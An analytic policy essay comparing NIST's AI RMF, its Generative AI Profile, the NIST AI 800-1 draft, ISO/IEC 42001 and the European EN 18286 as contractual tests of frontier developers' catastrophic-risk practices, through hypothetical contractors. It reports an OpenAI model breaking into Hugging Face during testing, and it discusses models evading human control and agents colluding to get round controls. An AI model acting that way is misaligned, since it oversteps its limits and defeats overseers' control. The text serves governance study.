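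The profile offers actions for only 49 of the 72 subcategories. It has none for MAP 1.5, MANAGE 1.1 or GOVERN 2.3, which cover setting risk tolerance, deciding whether to proceed and making executives responsible. These gaps exist because NIST built the profile around the work of a public group that concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (ways to trace where a piece of text or an image came from). Because of that focus, provenance features in four of the nine actions under MEASURE 2.7, the subcategory on security.

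### The eight questions

The table below assumes a favorable case for both documents, in which a contract makes every subcategory and every suggested action mandatory.

| Question | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile | Could B fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Requires no particular catastrophic hazard | Covers CBRN and cyberattacks, but not loss of control | Yes, by ignoring weapons or cyberattacks |
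| Stages | Test before deployment and regularly in operation | Plan tests before developing "highly capable" models | Yes, by testing only once, at release |
| Measurement | Developer chooses metrics and reports uncertainty | Advice on valid tests, but no baseline for added risk | Only through careless or undocumented work |
| Threshold | Developer sets its own tolerance | Developer sets its own "minimum thresholds" | Only by having none |
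| Safeguards | Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk | Test whether users can get round the safeguards | Only by not testing |
| Model weights | Evaluate and document security | Assess the risk of theft | Only by not assessing it |
| Who can stop | Executives take responsibility | Have a plan to halt | Only by having no plan or no one responsible |
| Evidence | Documents, and assessors who may be internal | Testers separate from developers | Yes, on independence |

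B can fail in several places, then, but always by leaving out an activity. It can't fail for having a limit of 3.

Some of the framework's partial answers are weaker than they look, including the one on timing. NIST advises managing risk throughout a system's life, but MEASURE 2.4, which covers monitoring a system's behaviour, applies "when in production". The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was not in production, so a company could have followed MEASURE 2.4 exactly without monitoring such a model.

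NIST calls for test results to be reported with measures of uncertainty. With only 50 people in each group, B would have to report an interval that reaches 3.5, which is above its tolerance. But NIST has no rule for what should happen next, so B could still compare its result of 1.8 with the tolerance and ignore the 3.5.

The safeguards row similarly requires A to test its safeguards but doesn't require them to work. Suppose A's "strong safeguards" were only a filter for the word "anthrax". A would carry out the profile's action by regularly testing whether users could get round the filter, even if the tests showed that a misspelling was enough. Likewise, an assessment of the security of model weights would be just as complete if it rated theft very likely as if it rated it unlikely. For actual security measures, NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and its older Risk Management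 Framework for information systems. A clause that says only "the NIST RMF" could therefore be read as referring to that older framework instead of the AI RMF.

MEASURE 1.3 allows internal experts "and/or" independent assessors, provided the internal experts were not the system's front-line developers. B could therefore keep the whole assessment in-house. Under MANAGE 1.4, the developer documents residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users. A government agency that buys the model is a downstream acquirer, so it could ask B for this documentation. But most victims of a biological weapon would be neither acquirers nor users, so B could leave the risks to them out of it.

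### The case for adapting the framework

NIST never offered the AI RMF as a pass-or-fail test, so it may seem unfair to judge it as one. NIST expects users to adapt the framework by writing profiles. A current profile describes how an organisation manages risk now, a target profile describes how it needs to manage risk, and the gap between the two becomes its work plan. On this view, the framework leaves risk tolerance for someone else to set. NIST lists legal requirements and policymakers among the influences on tolerance, so a government that set a tolerance by contract would be using the framework as intended.

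Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) support this defence in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They compared organising a developer's safety work by function, by stage of development and by the methods attackers use. They recommended that developers and policymakers start with the functional approach and the AI RMF, which had the most detailed material available. They then applied the first two approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023 and found several gaps, including the lack of a review before deployment tied to the results of risk assessments.

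Checking bidders against the AI RMF would quickly reveal one with no incident plan or with nobody in charge of risk. B's problem is different because B has all the right activities but a questionable number. Ee and colleagues acknowledged that a function-based approach makes it hard to set priorities or to judge whether the measures cover the threats.

They asked for two additions: agreement on which categories matter most for frontier developers, and a detailed catalogue of controls. They wanted the catalogue to follow the example of NIST's SP 800-53, which lists about 1,000 cybersecurity controls and had no AI equivalent in 2023. The Generative AI Profile added detail the following year, but only as suggestions, and it included no agreed priorities for frontier developers. Outside researchers have written profiles for general-purpose models, but in mid-2026 Dhiman still saw a widening gap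 between the AI RMF and both general-purpose models and AI agents.

The defence holds only if someone other than the contractor adapts the AI RMF. NIST has users build profiles from their own requirements, tolerances and resources, and it prescribes no template. If a contract requires only that the contractor adapt the AI RMF to catastrophic risk, B will adapt it to a limit of 3.

A contract would first have to make the relevant subcategories compulsory. It could then set the tolerance in one sentence: "For MAP 1.5 and MEASURE 2.6, the contractor shall use the risk tolerance that the agency has approved in writing before testing begins." Suppose the agency approves 1.5. B's model, at 1.8, would exceed the tolerance, and B would fail MEASURE 2.6 until it added stronger safeguards and showed that they work, even though the text of the AI RMF had not changed. The agency would need to specify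 the comparison group and the treatment of uncertainty in the same clause. Otherwise, B could rerun its trial with novices using last year's model as the comparison group and report 1.2.

The contract would also have to supplement the stopping passage. It would have to define when a catastrophic risk is "present", name someone outside the contractor's management to decide whether one is, add loss of control to the hazards, and extend monitoring to models that only the contractor's own staff use. These additions are compatible with the AI RMF, but very few of them come from it. An agency also needs people who can justify approving 1.5 and rejecting 3, and many contracting offices hoped that citing a standard would let them do without that expertise.

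## What NIST AI 800-1 settles and leaves open

AI 800-1 is much closer to a frontier developer's daily work than the AI RMF. The second public draft, from January 2025, covers the kind of harm Contractor B's trial was meant to measure. B would have to document far more under this draft than under the AI RMF, but it could still keep its limit of 3.

### Four layers and seven objectives

NIST arranged the draft in four layers. An objective is an outcome the developer aims for, and a practice is a suggested way of reaching it. Recommendations describe how to carry out the practice well. Documentation is a list of what the developer could record to show whether and how it did so. The draft has 20 practices and 36 items of documentation under seven objectives:

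1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure misuse risk.
5. Mitigate it before deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

A developer may replace any practice in the draft with one of its own. NIST suggests that a developer who does this keep a similar level of documentation and explain why the alternative works at least as well. If a contract made that suggestion binding, the developer could still depart from the draft, but it would have to give an assessor its reasons.

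### One threat profile, step by step

Suppose B follows the draft from the start. Under Practice 1.2, it lists its threat profiles before training begins. A threat profile sets out who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. B takes its actor and scenario from the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The actor is a lone individual with little expertise and few resources who wants to release a known pathogen that spreads between people. B writes that the model could help most with planning and with troubleshooting failed laboratory steps. It also records how it chose its profiles, why it thinks they are comprehensive enough, and how it will update them.

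Practice 1.3 adds a risk assessment for each profile, covering how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. B notes that the harm could be mass casualties, that the materials are hard to get, and that few people are both willing and able to cause it. Where it can, B also compares its past predictions with what happened after similar models were released, which is a useful check on a developer whose forecasts are always reassuring.

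Next, under Practice 2.1, B matches capabilities to safeguards. The appendix sorts seven task categories into three groups by how harmful they could be. Laboratory assistance falls in the middle group, "High-Impact Dual-Use", for which NIST suggests that a developer might verify users' identities and institutions and monitor them more closely. B decides to apply those checks only above its limit of 3. The documentation for this practice includes the criteria B used and an explanation of why the safeguards are adequate, so B has to justify the limit of 3, but the draft gives no criteria for rejecting a justification.

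B then runs its trial under Practice 4.1 and gets its result of 1.8. It records the tasks, the results, a representative part of the data, and the method "in enough detail to reproduce it", including the prompts and model settings. It also analyses how far success at a harmless laboratory task predicts success with a real weapon.

For Practice 4.2, B hires a red team to try to bypass its safeguards. B records the team's goal, expertise, time, resources and level of access to the model, and how far the team got. Under Practice 5.1, B lists the safeguards in place and summarises the evidence that they work. Because 1.8 is below 3, these are its ordinary safeguards, and B releases the model.

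### Where a developer could fall short

B's file is complete, but its trial may not be good enough. In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST says that uplift studies generally need samples large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes". With 50 people in each group, B's confidence interval ran up to 3.5, so B has not ruled out a ratio of 3, which is the point at which B itself starts to worry. With about 90 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would end just below 3. The AI RMF has no comparable rule, and B could report the same interval under it and carry on. (B could get round the rule by declaring that only a ratio of 4 is concerning.)

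The appendix also advises on details that can spoil a trial. Participants' skill should match the threat profile, and a preliminary test is a better guide to skill than self-reports. The two groups should not share information. Analysts should closely examine the best performers, because a few novices who do very well may matter more than a modest average. When different tests of the same model conflict, developers can err on the side of caution.

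NIST AI 800-1 advises that a red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or money than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. Any stand-in task should be at least as easy as the real one, since failure at a harder task would be little evidence that a real attack would fail.

NIST AI 800-1 recommends that a developer establish evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. This would catch Contractor A if its "strong safeguards" were only a filter for the word "anthrax". A's red team would get past the filter with a misspelling, and A would have to record that and could no longer count the filter as protection. By contrast, A could satisfy the Generative AI Profile by testing the filter regularly, however badly the filter performed.

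The draft's firmest advice is about model theft. In Practice 3.2, NIST says that a developer should build a model that relies on secrecy to prevent misuse only if it has sufficiently addressed the risk of the model being stolen. If the developer learns that this risk has increased, it should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. So B could fail by learning of a security hole in March and continuing to train as before until June. Showing that B's security was too weak to begin with would be harder, because NIST asks only for measures "commensurate with risk" and doesn't set a level on a published scale such as RAND's.

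The two appendices also give different advice on security. In the biological one, NIST says a developer may not need the highest level of protection for its weights unless its own assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. In the cyber one, it says plans should consider attackers potentially up to nation states. B trains one set of weights, so if it has both kinds of threat profile, it should presumably protect those weights against the stronger attacker.

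For dangerous capabilities, as opposed to theft, NIST AI 800-1's advice to stop development is weaker than it looks. Its table of example mitigations has a row headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the text beside it says only that significant changes to the development plan "may be appropriate", including a delay if necessary.

### What the developer still decides

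NIST introduces the practices as examples of how organisations can meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks of their models. This leaves the judgement to the developers. Under Practice 5.3, a developer records its basis for deciding that a deployment's risks were within its own risk tolerance. B can meet this practice by recording that 1.8 is below its tolerance of 3.

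B may even be able to raise its tolerance later. In Practice 2.1, NIST advises developers to revisit their planned safeguards when the factors behind their risk tolerance change, and gives "increases in expected benefits" as an example. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since a model that speeds up vaccine research may be worth some added risk. But NIST does not say whose benefits count, so B could cite a large new customer as a benefit.

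However, NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk a developer will accept, with a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain. Harms from biological weapons are both. If B set a margin of half its limit, it would act at 1.5, as A does. But the draft sets no minimum margin and recommends only that developers "consider" one, so B could follow the recommendation by briefly considering a margin and adopting none.

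NIST also acknowledges that the field is immature. It describes many safeguards as brittle and admits that test results may not carry over to the real world. In a footnote, it concedes that developers may be unable to meet some objectives fully in the current state of the science. This is probably true, but B's lawyers would quote it in B's defence if the government alleged a breach of contract.

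### Only what the model adds

NIST counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. This is reasonable, because withholding a model would protect nobody if a novice could find the same instructions in a library. The problem is that this baseline includes other AI models. NIST tells developers to allow for the tools that threat actors already have, "such as existing models", and sets no date for the comparison.

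The draft therefore allows both contractors to compare their models with last year's, which lowers each ratio to 1.2. The appendix mentions internet use and bioinformatics software as baselines, so both contractors could defend either comparison.

The effect builds up over time. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. After five models, their success rate would rise from 20% to about 50%, though no single release would cross even A's limit. AI 800-1 has no equivalent of Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline, so a contract that cites it would need to supply one.

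### Why loss of control falls outside

The draft covers deliberate misuse only, and NIST expressly excludes accidental harms to public safety. (The biological appendix strays slightly from this by suggesting that developers may also consider unintentional harm from careless researchers.)

The draft covers "dual-use foundation models", and one of the dangerous abilities that can make a model count as one is evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Yet none of the 20 practices deals with what such a model might do on its own. Every threat profile begins with a threat actor who uses the model. When the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, no person was misusing it, so a developer working through Practice 1.2 would have had no threat actor to name in the profile.

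Two organisations raised this gap in March 2025, well before that breach. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) accepts the focus on misuse but encourages NIST to write a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) instead proposes expanding the draft's Practice 3.1, which already covers insider threats from employees who steal or misuse a model. The institute wanted NIST to treat the model as a possible insider too, because an AI agent with legitimate access might drift from its intended task or collude with other agents to get round controls. It called this an underdeveloped area of research at the time.

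Treating the model as an insider would fit the draft's structure well, because it supplies the actor the draft is missing. It would still need new safeguards, since limiting which employees can access the weights does little about a model already running inside the company with access to the company's tools.

NIST has since worked on the subject elsewhere. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency published a report in November on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers harms from malfunction and unintended actions as well as misuse. It gathers participants' views and lists future work, including possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, but it is not the companion document that the Center for AI Policy asked for.

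### What the appendices add

The seven objectives and their practices take up about 16 pages, and the two appendices on particular threats take up 28. Without the appendices, the draft would be a fairly general guide to managing misuse.

The biological appendix separates technical barriers, such as a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, from operational ones, such as getting equipment, and motivational ones, such as thinking the project is too difficult. A chatbot might make the work look manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up. B's trial measures only the technical barriers. NIST suggests that uplift studies could also track changes in participants' confidence and motivation, so an assessor could reasonably ask B why its trial doesn't.

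The cyber appendix comes closer to a calculation. A model can increase attacks by automating work, making each attempt more likely to succeed or letting more people attempt attacks. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each operation now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model increases harm from that kind of attack by 25%. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

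So a developer could estimate that its model adds 25% to the annual damage from, for example, ransomware. The appendix contains no threshold for unacceptable added damage, so two developers could follow the method and both arrive at 25%, yet one could release its model while the other holds its model back.

The appendices are also worded more loosely than the main text. Most of their sentences describe what organisations "can" or "may" do. NIST notes in both appendices that some section numbers and cross-references may not match the main document, so a clause that cites a passage from an appendix should quote it.

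### What commenters wanted changed

The Center for AI Policy made the request that bears most directly on B. It wanted NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. This would stop B from running its trial, seeing 1.8 and only then choosing 3, but B could still choose 3 at the outset because companies would still set their own limits. The group also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns, and to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.

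In comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI (2024) objected to deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing its estimated risk with a risk threshold. They wanted the guidance to allow capability thresholds, which specify the safeguards required once a model has a given capability. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

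The second draft has developers map capabilities to safeguards and explain why the safeguards are adequate. These steps roughly correspond to capability thresholds and a safety case. But none of its practices is to adopt a safety framework. The closest is Practice 2.2, which covers an organisational plan for managing misuse risk. An agency judging a safety framework against AI 800-1 therefore has to decide for itself which of the 20 practices the framework should contain.

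Schuett and colleagues also doubted that developers could tell whether the guidance applied to them. They estimated that companies had publicly released at least 180 models of the relevant size and type, and thought few if any posed serious risks at the time. They suggested naming some models as clearly covered, such as any trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and letting developers of weaker models follow a lighter version of the guidance. The second draft keeps the first draft's definition. This matters little for a contract with a frontier developer, because the contract can name the model it covers.

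Industry groups mostly wanted adjustments to the first draft. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called it an important first step and praised its clarity about how hard misuse risk is to measure. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for guidelines tailored to both closed and open-source models. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

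The second draft allows for developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. Objective 3 applies only "if necessary", and the advice to halt development covers only models that rely on confidentiality. If B planned to publish its weights, that advice would not apply to it, even though publishing would let any would-be poisoner download a copy. NIST addresses this risk elsewhere by warning that developers have very little ability to recall published weights and by suggesting that they first offer a model through their own servers. It also recommends red-teaming at each level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the weights.

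The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the 2023 paper on adapting the AI RMF, made a more technical request in its response to the first draft. It asked NIST to consider what a model can do with outside tools as well as on its own. The second draft covers this at length. NIST cites pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks once they had bioinformatics software and somewhere to run code. A developer that tested its model without tools could miss that improvement.

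### The eight questions

As with the AI RMF, the table assumes that a contract makes everything in the draft mandatory, including the recommendations and appendices.

| Question | AI 800-1, second draft | Could B fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Deliberate misuse, with detail on chemical, biological and cyber threats, but not loss of control | Yes, by leaving out an obvious threat |
| Stages | Before, during and after training, and after release | Yes, by writing threat profiles after training |
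| Measurement | Thorough, reproducible tests with adequate samples, but no fixed baseline | Yes, through a weak test |
| Threshold | Developer applies its own risk tolerance | Only by having none |
| Safeguards | In proportion to risk, with evidence that they work | Yes, by relying on untested ones |
| Model weights | Security in proportion to risk; adjust or halt if the risk of theft rises | Yes, by ignoring a known weakness |
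| Who can stop | Plan how to decide on deployment; names nobody | Only by having no plan |
| Evidence | 36 items of documentation | Yes, through missing records |

B can fail on more points under AI 800-1 than under the AI RMF, including some that concern the quality of its work. AI 800-1 is weaker on who can stop a release, since the AI RMF at least makes executives responsible. It is also weak on independence, which is one of several factors to consider in choosing a red team, and B's own staff could run the capability tests.

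Two assessors with B's file would probably agree on whether the trial was large enough and whether the red team had enough time. They would also have B's written reasons for its limit, which they might not have had under the AI RMF. They could still disagree about whether those reasons are convincing, and the draft would support either view. The draft's documentation lists are most worth keeping, because a contract could turn them into duties with little rewriting.

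### Citing a draft whose executive order is gone

The draft of NIST AI 800-1 can still serve as a benchmark in contracts after the revocation of President Biden's executive order. The draft was always voluntary, so the revocation did not change its legal force. A contract that requires a contractor to follow the draft is binding because the contractor signed it. NIST took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order, but the draft's glossary includes the definition, so readers can apply it without consulting the order.

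NIST also cited the National AI Initiative Act as a basis for the draft, and revoking the order did not repeal that Act. The footnote places the relevant section in title 14 of the US Code instead of title 15, a harmless error that a final version would probably have corrected.

A bigger problem is that AI 800-1 has no active owner for B and the agency to consult if they disagree about what "commensurate with risk" means. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the centre that wrote AI 800-1 had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has since released the draft on evaluating uplift, so it is still producing guidance, though on a narrower subject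 than AI 800-1.

A contractor could also argue that the government has abandoned AI 800-1, so an agency can't reasonably hold a company to it. The agency could reply that NIST never withdrew the draft and that the advice on running a sound trial does not depend on who is president. That reply works well for the advice on sample sizes and red teams, but less well for the passages on proportion and tolerance, where B would also be relying on the draft.

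## What ISO/IEC 42001 settles and leaves open

A drafter has to turn NIST's advice into duties before a contractor can breach it. ISO/IEC 42001 already sets duties, but many of them require the contractor to write a rule, such as Contractor B's limit of 3, and then follow it.

### Clauses 4 to 10 and Annex A

India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international text. The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10:

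- **Clause 4:** the organisation works out its circumstances, who has a stake in its AI systems, and which of its activities the management system will cover.
- **Clause 5:** top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6:** the organisation plans how to deal with risk.
- **Clause 7:** it provides resources, competent staff and controlled records.
- **Clause 8:** it carries out its plans.
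- **Clause 9:** it checks its own performance.
- **Clause 10:** it corrects failures and improves the system.

Every organisation that claims conformity must meet all seven clauses. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, under nine headings such as data, impact assessment and relations with suppliers. The annex states that an organisation need not use every control and can design its own, even though ISO labels the annex "normative", a word that usually marks binding text.

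In a Statement of Applicability, the organisation lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, B can justify excluding control A.3.3, a process for reporting concerns about the company's role with an AI system, by writing that its risk assessment found no need for it. Annex B suggests that the process include anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. If B keeps the control, it has to consider this guidance but can leave it out without giving a reason.

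Under Clause 4.3, the organisation also decides what the whole system covers. Manimbo (2026), writing for the certification firm Schellman in *Understanding ISO 42001*, says organisations can scope their certification as they see fit. B could include the product it sells to the government and leave out the research division that trains its models. None of the duties described below would then apply to an unreleased model.

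### From risk criteria to residual risk

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to establish "AI risk criteria" that help it distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. B records a limit of 3 and A records 1.5, and ISO places no upper bound on either. A note to the clause lets each organisation adopt a "vision of risk adapted to its context". The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which covers good effects as well as bad ones.

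Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, assess their consequences and likelihood, determine the level of each risk, compare it with its risk criteria, and decide which risks to treat first. The organisation has to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, so B can't record a biological attack only as damage to its reputation.

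B must still connect its result of 1.8 to the chance and severity of an attack before it counts as a level of risk in this sense. Ziosi and colleagues found this connection missing from many safety frameworks, so the clause's requirement is useful. But B could meet it with one line in a table that rates any ratio below 3 as "low risk". B might even leave out likelihood, which the organisation assesses only "where applicable", by arguing that nobody can estimate it for such a rare event.

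The clause is stricter about method. The organisation must design its process so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". If B compared this year's model with unaided novices and next year's model with novices using an older AI system, the two ratios would not be comparable, and an assessor could object. Neither NIST document clearly rules out that switch.

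B's small trial is also open to challenge. Even if B measured the true success rates, repeat trials with 50 people in each group would, by chance alone, give a ratio below A's limit of 1.5 more than a quarter of the time and above B's limit of 3 about one time in 12. Such results are hard to call consistent. However, ISO sets no minimum sample size, so an assessor would need to know some statistics to raise the objection.

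Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, or deciding what to do about the risks. A's result exceeds its own limit, so A has to choose treatment options and the controls needed to carry them out. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary controls. The annex is little help because most of its controls concern processes and documents, and none is a filter for dangerous requests or a way to train a model to refuse. A has to find such measures elsewhere and add them to its Statement of Applicability.

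Finally, the "designated management" approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risks. The organisation chooses who that is, so B can designate the vice-president who promised to deliver the model by March.

### Foreseeable misuse

Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, is the requirement that bears most directly on catastrophic risk. The organisation has to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. B has run a trial to see whether its model helps novices make a biological weapon, so it could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable, and an impact assessment that left it out would not conform.

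Loss of control is harder to classify, since a model that acts against everyone's intentions is not being misused. But the process must also cover consequences of "the development, provision or use" of AI systems. An assessor could argue that when a model breaks into another company's systems during testing, as OpenAI's did, the break-in is a consequence of development. On this reading, the clause is broader than AI 800-1, where every threat profile starts with a human threat actor.

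The weakness is that everything depends on such readings. Clauses 4 to 10 do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The only global danger they name is climate change, which every organisation has to check for relevance. Once B has documented that misuse of its model could cause mass casualties, Clause 6.1.4 further requires it only to "consider" that result in its risk assessment, where the limit is still 3.

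### What the companion standards add

ISO/IEC 23894 is a guide to building risk management into an organisation's AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for help in deciding how much risk to accept and in analysing effects on people outside the organisation. But the guide does not specify how much risk is acceptable. ISO says its application "can be customized to any organization and its context", which was also the difficulty with the criteria in Clause 6.1.1.

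ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, expands on the impact assessment, as Dhiman notes. It gives guidance on when to assess a system, who should be responsible, what to record and how the organisation can set its own thresholds for sensitive uses. B would probably write a better impact assessment with this guide, and a reviewer would find the result easier to follow.

A contract that cites only ISO/IEC 42001 does not make either companion standard binding. Clause 2 makes only one other document part of the requirements, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms. A drafter who wants the companion standards to bind the contractor must cite them too and turn their guidance into duties.

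### What a management system catches

Suppose B's next model scores 3.4 and the sales team releases it before anyone has added strong safeguards. B has broken its own rule, and ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger on such violations than either NIST document.

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibility for making sure the AI management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the organisation follows its own requirements and those of the standard. The auditors can be employees, but the organisation must select them so that the audits are objective and impartial. It must report the results to the relevant managers, and top management must consider trends in them when it reviews the system under Clause 9.3.

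The failure to apply the limit is a nonconformity, so Clause 10.2 requires B to correct the problem, deal with the consequences, find out why it happened, check whether it has happened elsewhere, and later review whether the correction worked. B must also keep evidence of each step. A company that ignores its own safety framework under commercial pressure would find that hard to hide from a competent auditor.

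Manimbo argues that many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses, such as unclear accountability or gaps in monitoring, as well as from algorithms. Schellman sells audits, so it has an interest in this argument, but OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face supports it. ISO/IEC 42001 might not have prevented that failure, because Clause 9.1 lets the organisation decide what to monitor, and OpenAI could have underestimated the model in that decision too. If the lapse had counted as a nonconformity, the standard would at least have required OpenAI to look for the same mistake in its other training runs.

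The rules on safeguards have a similar strength and limit. Clause 8.3 requires an organisation to verify that its risk treatment is effective and, if it is not, to review it and update the plan. But ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves "planned results", so the result depends on what the organisation planned. Suppose A's only safeguard is a filter for the word "anthrax". The filter is effective if A planned only to block that word, but not if A planned to stop novices from getting help with weapons, because a user can get past it by misspelling the word.

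B could also deal with its score of 3.4 more easily by raising the limit to 4 before release. Clause 6.3 requires B to make changes to its management system "in a planned manner", but doesn't require the changes to improve safety.

### The eight questions

The table assumes, in ISO/IEC 42001's favor, that B puts its whole company in scope and adopts all 38 controls.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | Could B fail? |
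|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Foreseeable misuse and effects on society, but no named catastrophic hazard | Yes, by ignoring weapons |
| Stages | At planned intervals and when significant changes occur | Yes, by skipping an assessment after a major change |
| Measurement | Process capable of consistent, valid and comparable results | Yes, by switching comparison groups |
| Threshold | Developer sets its own risk criteria | Only by having none |
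| Safeguards | Developer chooses them and verifies that they achieve what it planned | Yes, by keeping ones that fail its own test |
| Model weights | No specific control | Only by neglecting a risk it has identified |
| Who can stop | Designated management accepts residual risk | Only by having no approval |
| Evidence | Records, internal audits and management reviews | Yes, through missing records or audits |

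On security, B has to treat the risk of weight theft only if its own assessment rates that risk as unacceptable. ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001 in a package with ISO/IEC 27001, its information security standard. ISO/IEC 27001 is also a management system standard, so the pair would not give an assessor a fixed level of protection such as RAND's level 4.

ISO/IEC 42001 says less than the AI RMF about who can stop development. Clauses 4 to 10 contain no equivalent of NIST's sentence about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present. The closest control is A.6.2.5, which requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". B can treat this as a release gate, but B decides which requirements are appropriate.

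The standard does allow a customer to set its own limit. Clause 4.1 lists contractual obligations among the things an organisation may need to consider, and the AI policy in Clause 5.2 must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements". If an agency's contract set a limit of 1.5, B could include that limit in its management system, and B's own auditors could then check B against it. Dhiman similarly describes the standard as governing an organisation's processes and leaving context, contract or law to define unacceptable risk.

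### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The European Union had to decide whether following ISO/IEC 42001 should satisfy Article 17 of its AI Act. That article requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to run a quality management system. If the European Commission lists a standard for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. A US agency that accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of an adequate safety framework would give contractors a similar advantage.

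The Commission decided against it. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had been comparing international AI standards with the Act since before the Act became law. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) identified gaps that needed further European work. After the Act passed in 2024, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* set out what a suitable standard would need and described ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act.

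The main reason is that the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, whereas the JRC found that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The JRC also wanted standards to have requirements clear enough to verify and to cover the product throughout its life, while existing ones mostly covered the organisation. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, which would rule out ISO/IEC 23894 even though the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in February 2024.

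The JRC's criticism is slightly harsh on ISO/IEC 42001, which does require organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies, so B must include the victims of an attack in its file. But B identifies risks from its own objectives and judges them by its own criteria, so it decides how much the victims' interests count. The criticism is correct on that point. The JRC still thought some of the standard's clauses were worth reusing.

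The JRC researchers wrote that their views were not necessarily the European Commission's, but the Commission has since given the same reason itself. It stated that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system the Act requires, and that it therefore requested a new standard. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, took on the work. ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) that the committee adopted a proposal for the new standard in 2024 and declined to develop two related ones jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context".

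### What changed in EN 18286

The result is EN 18286, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), keeps much of the structure of ISO/IEC 42001 and adapts several of its clauses, but it redefines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm includes injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The chance of missing a sales target would therefore count as a risk under ISO's definition but not under this one.

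The draft also separates two kinds of risk that Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 combines. One clause of the draft covers risks to the management system, such as a shortage of trained staff. Another covers risks from the AI system, which the provider has to manage with the aim of "a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". The draft includes a note warning readers not to confuse the two.

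Exceptions also work differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, B can exclude a control that its own risk assessment makes unnecessary. Under the European draft, a provider may choose another technical solution but must document objective evidence that it still meets each of the Act's essential requirements.

The draft is also more specific about testing. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and the tests must be reproducible. B could meet this with its limit of 3, because the provider still chooses the figure. The JRC had accepted that standards might not be able to prescribe thresholds for every system, but for accuracy it wanted providers to show that their thresholds suited the aims of the law. Applying this to B would mean justifying 3 as a limit that protects the public, and an authority could reject the justification.

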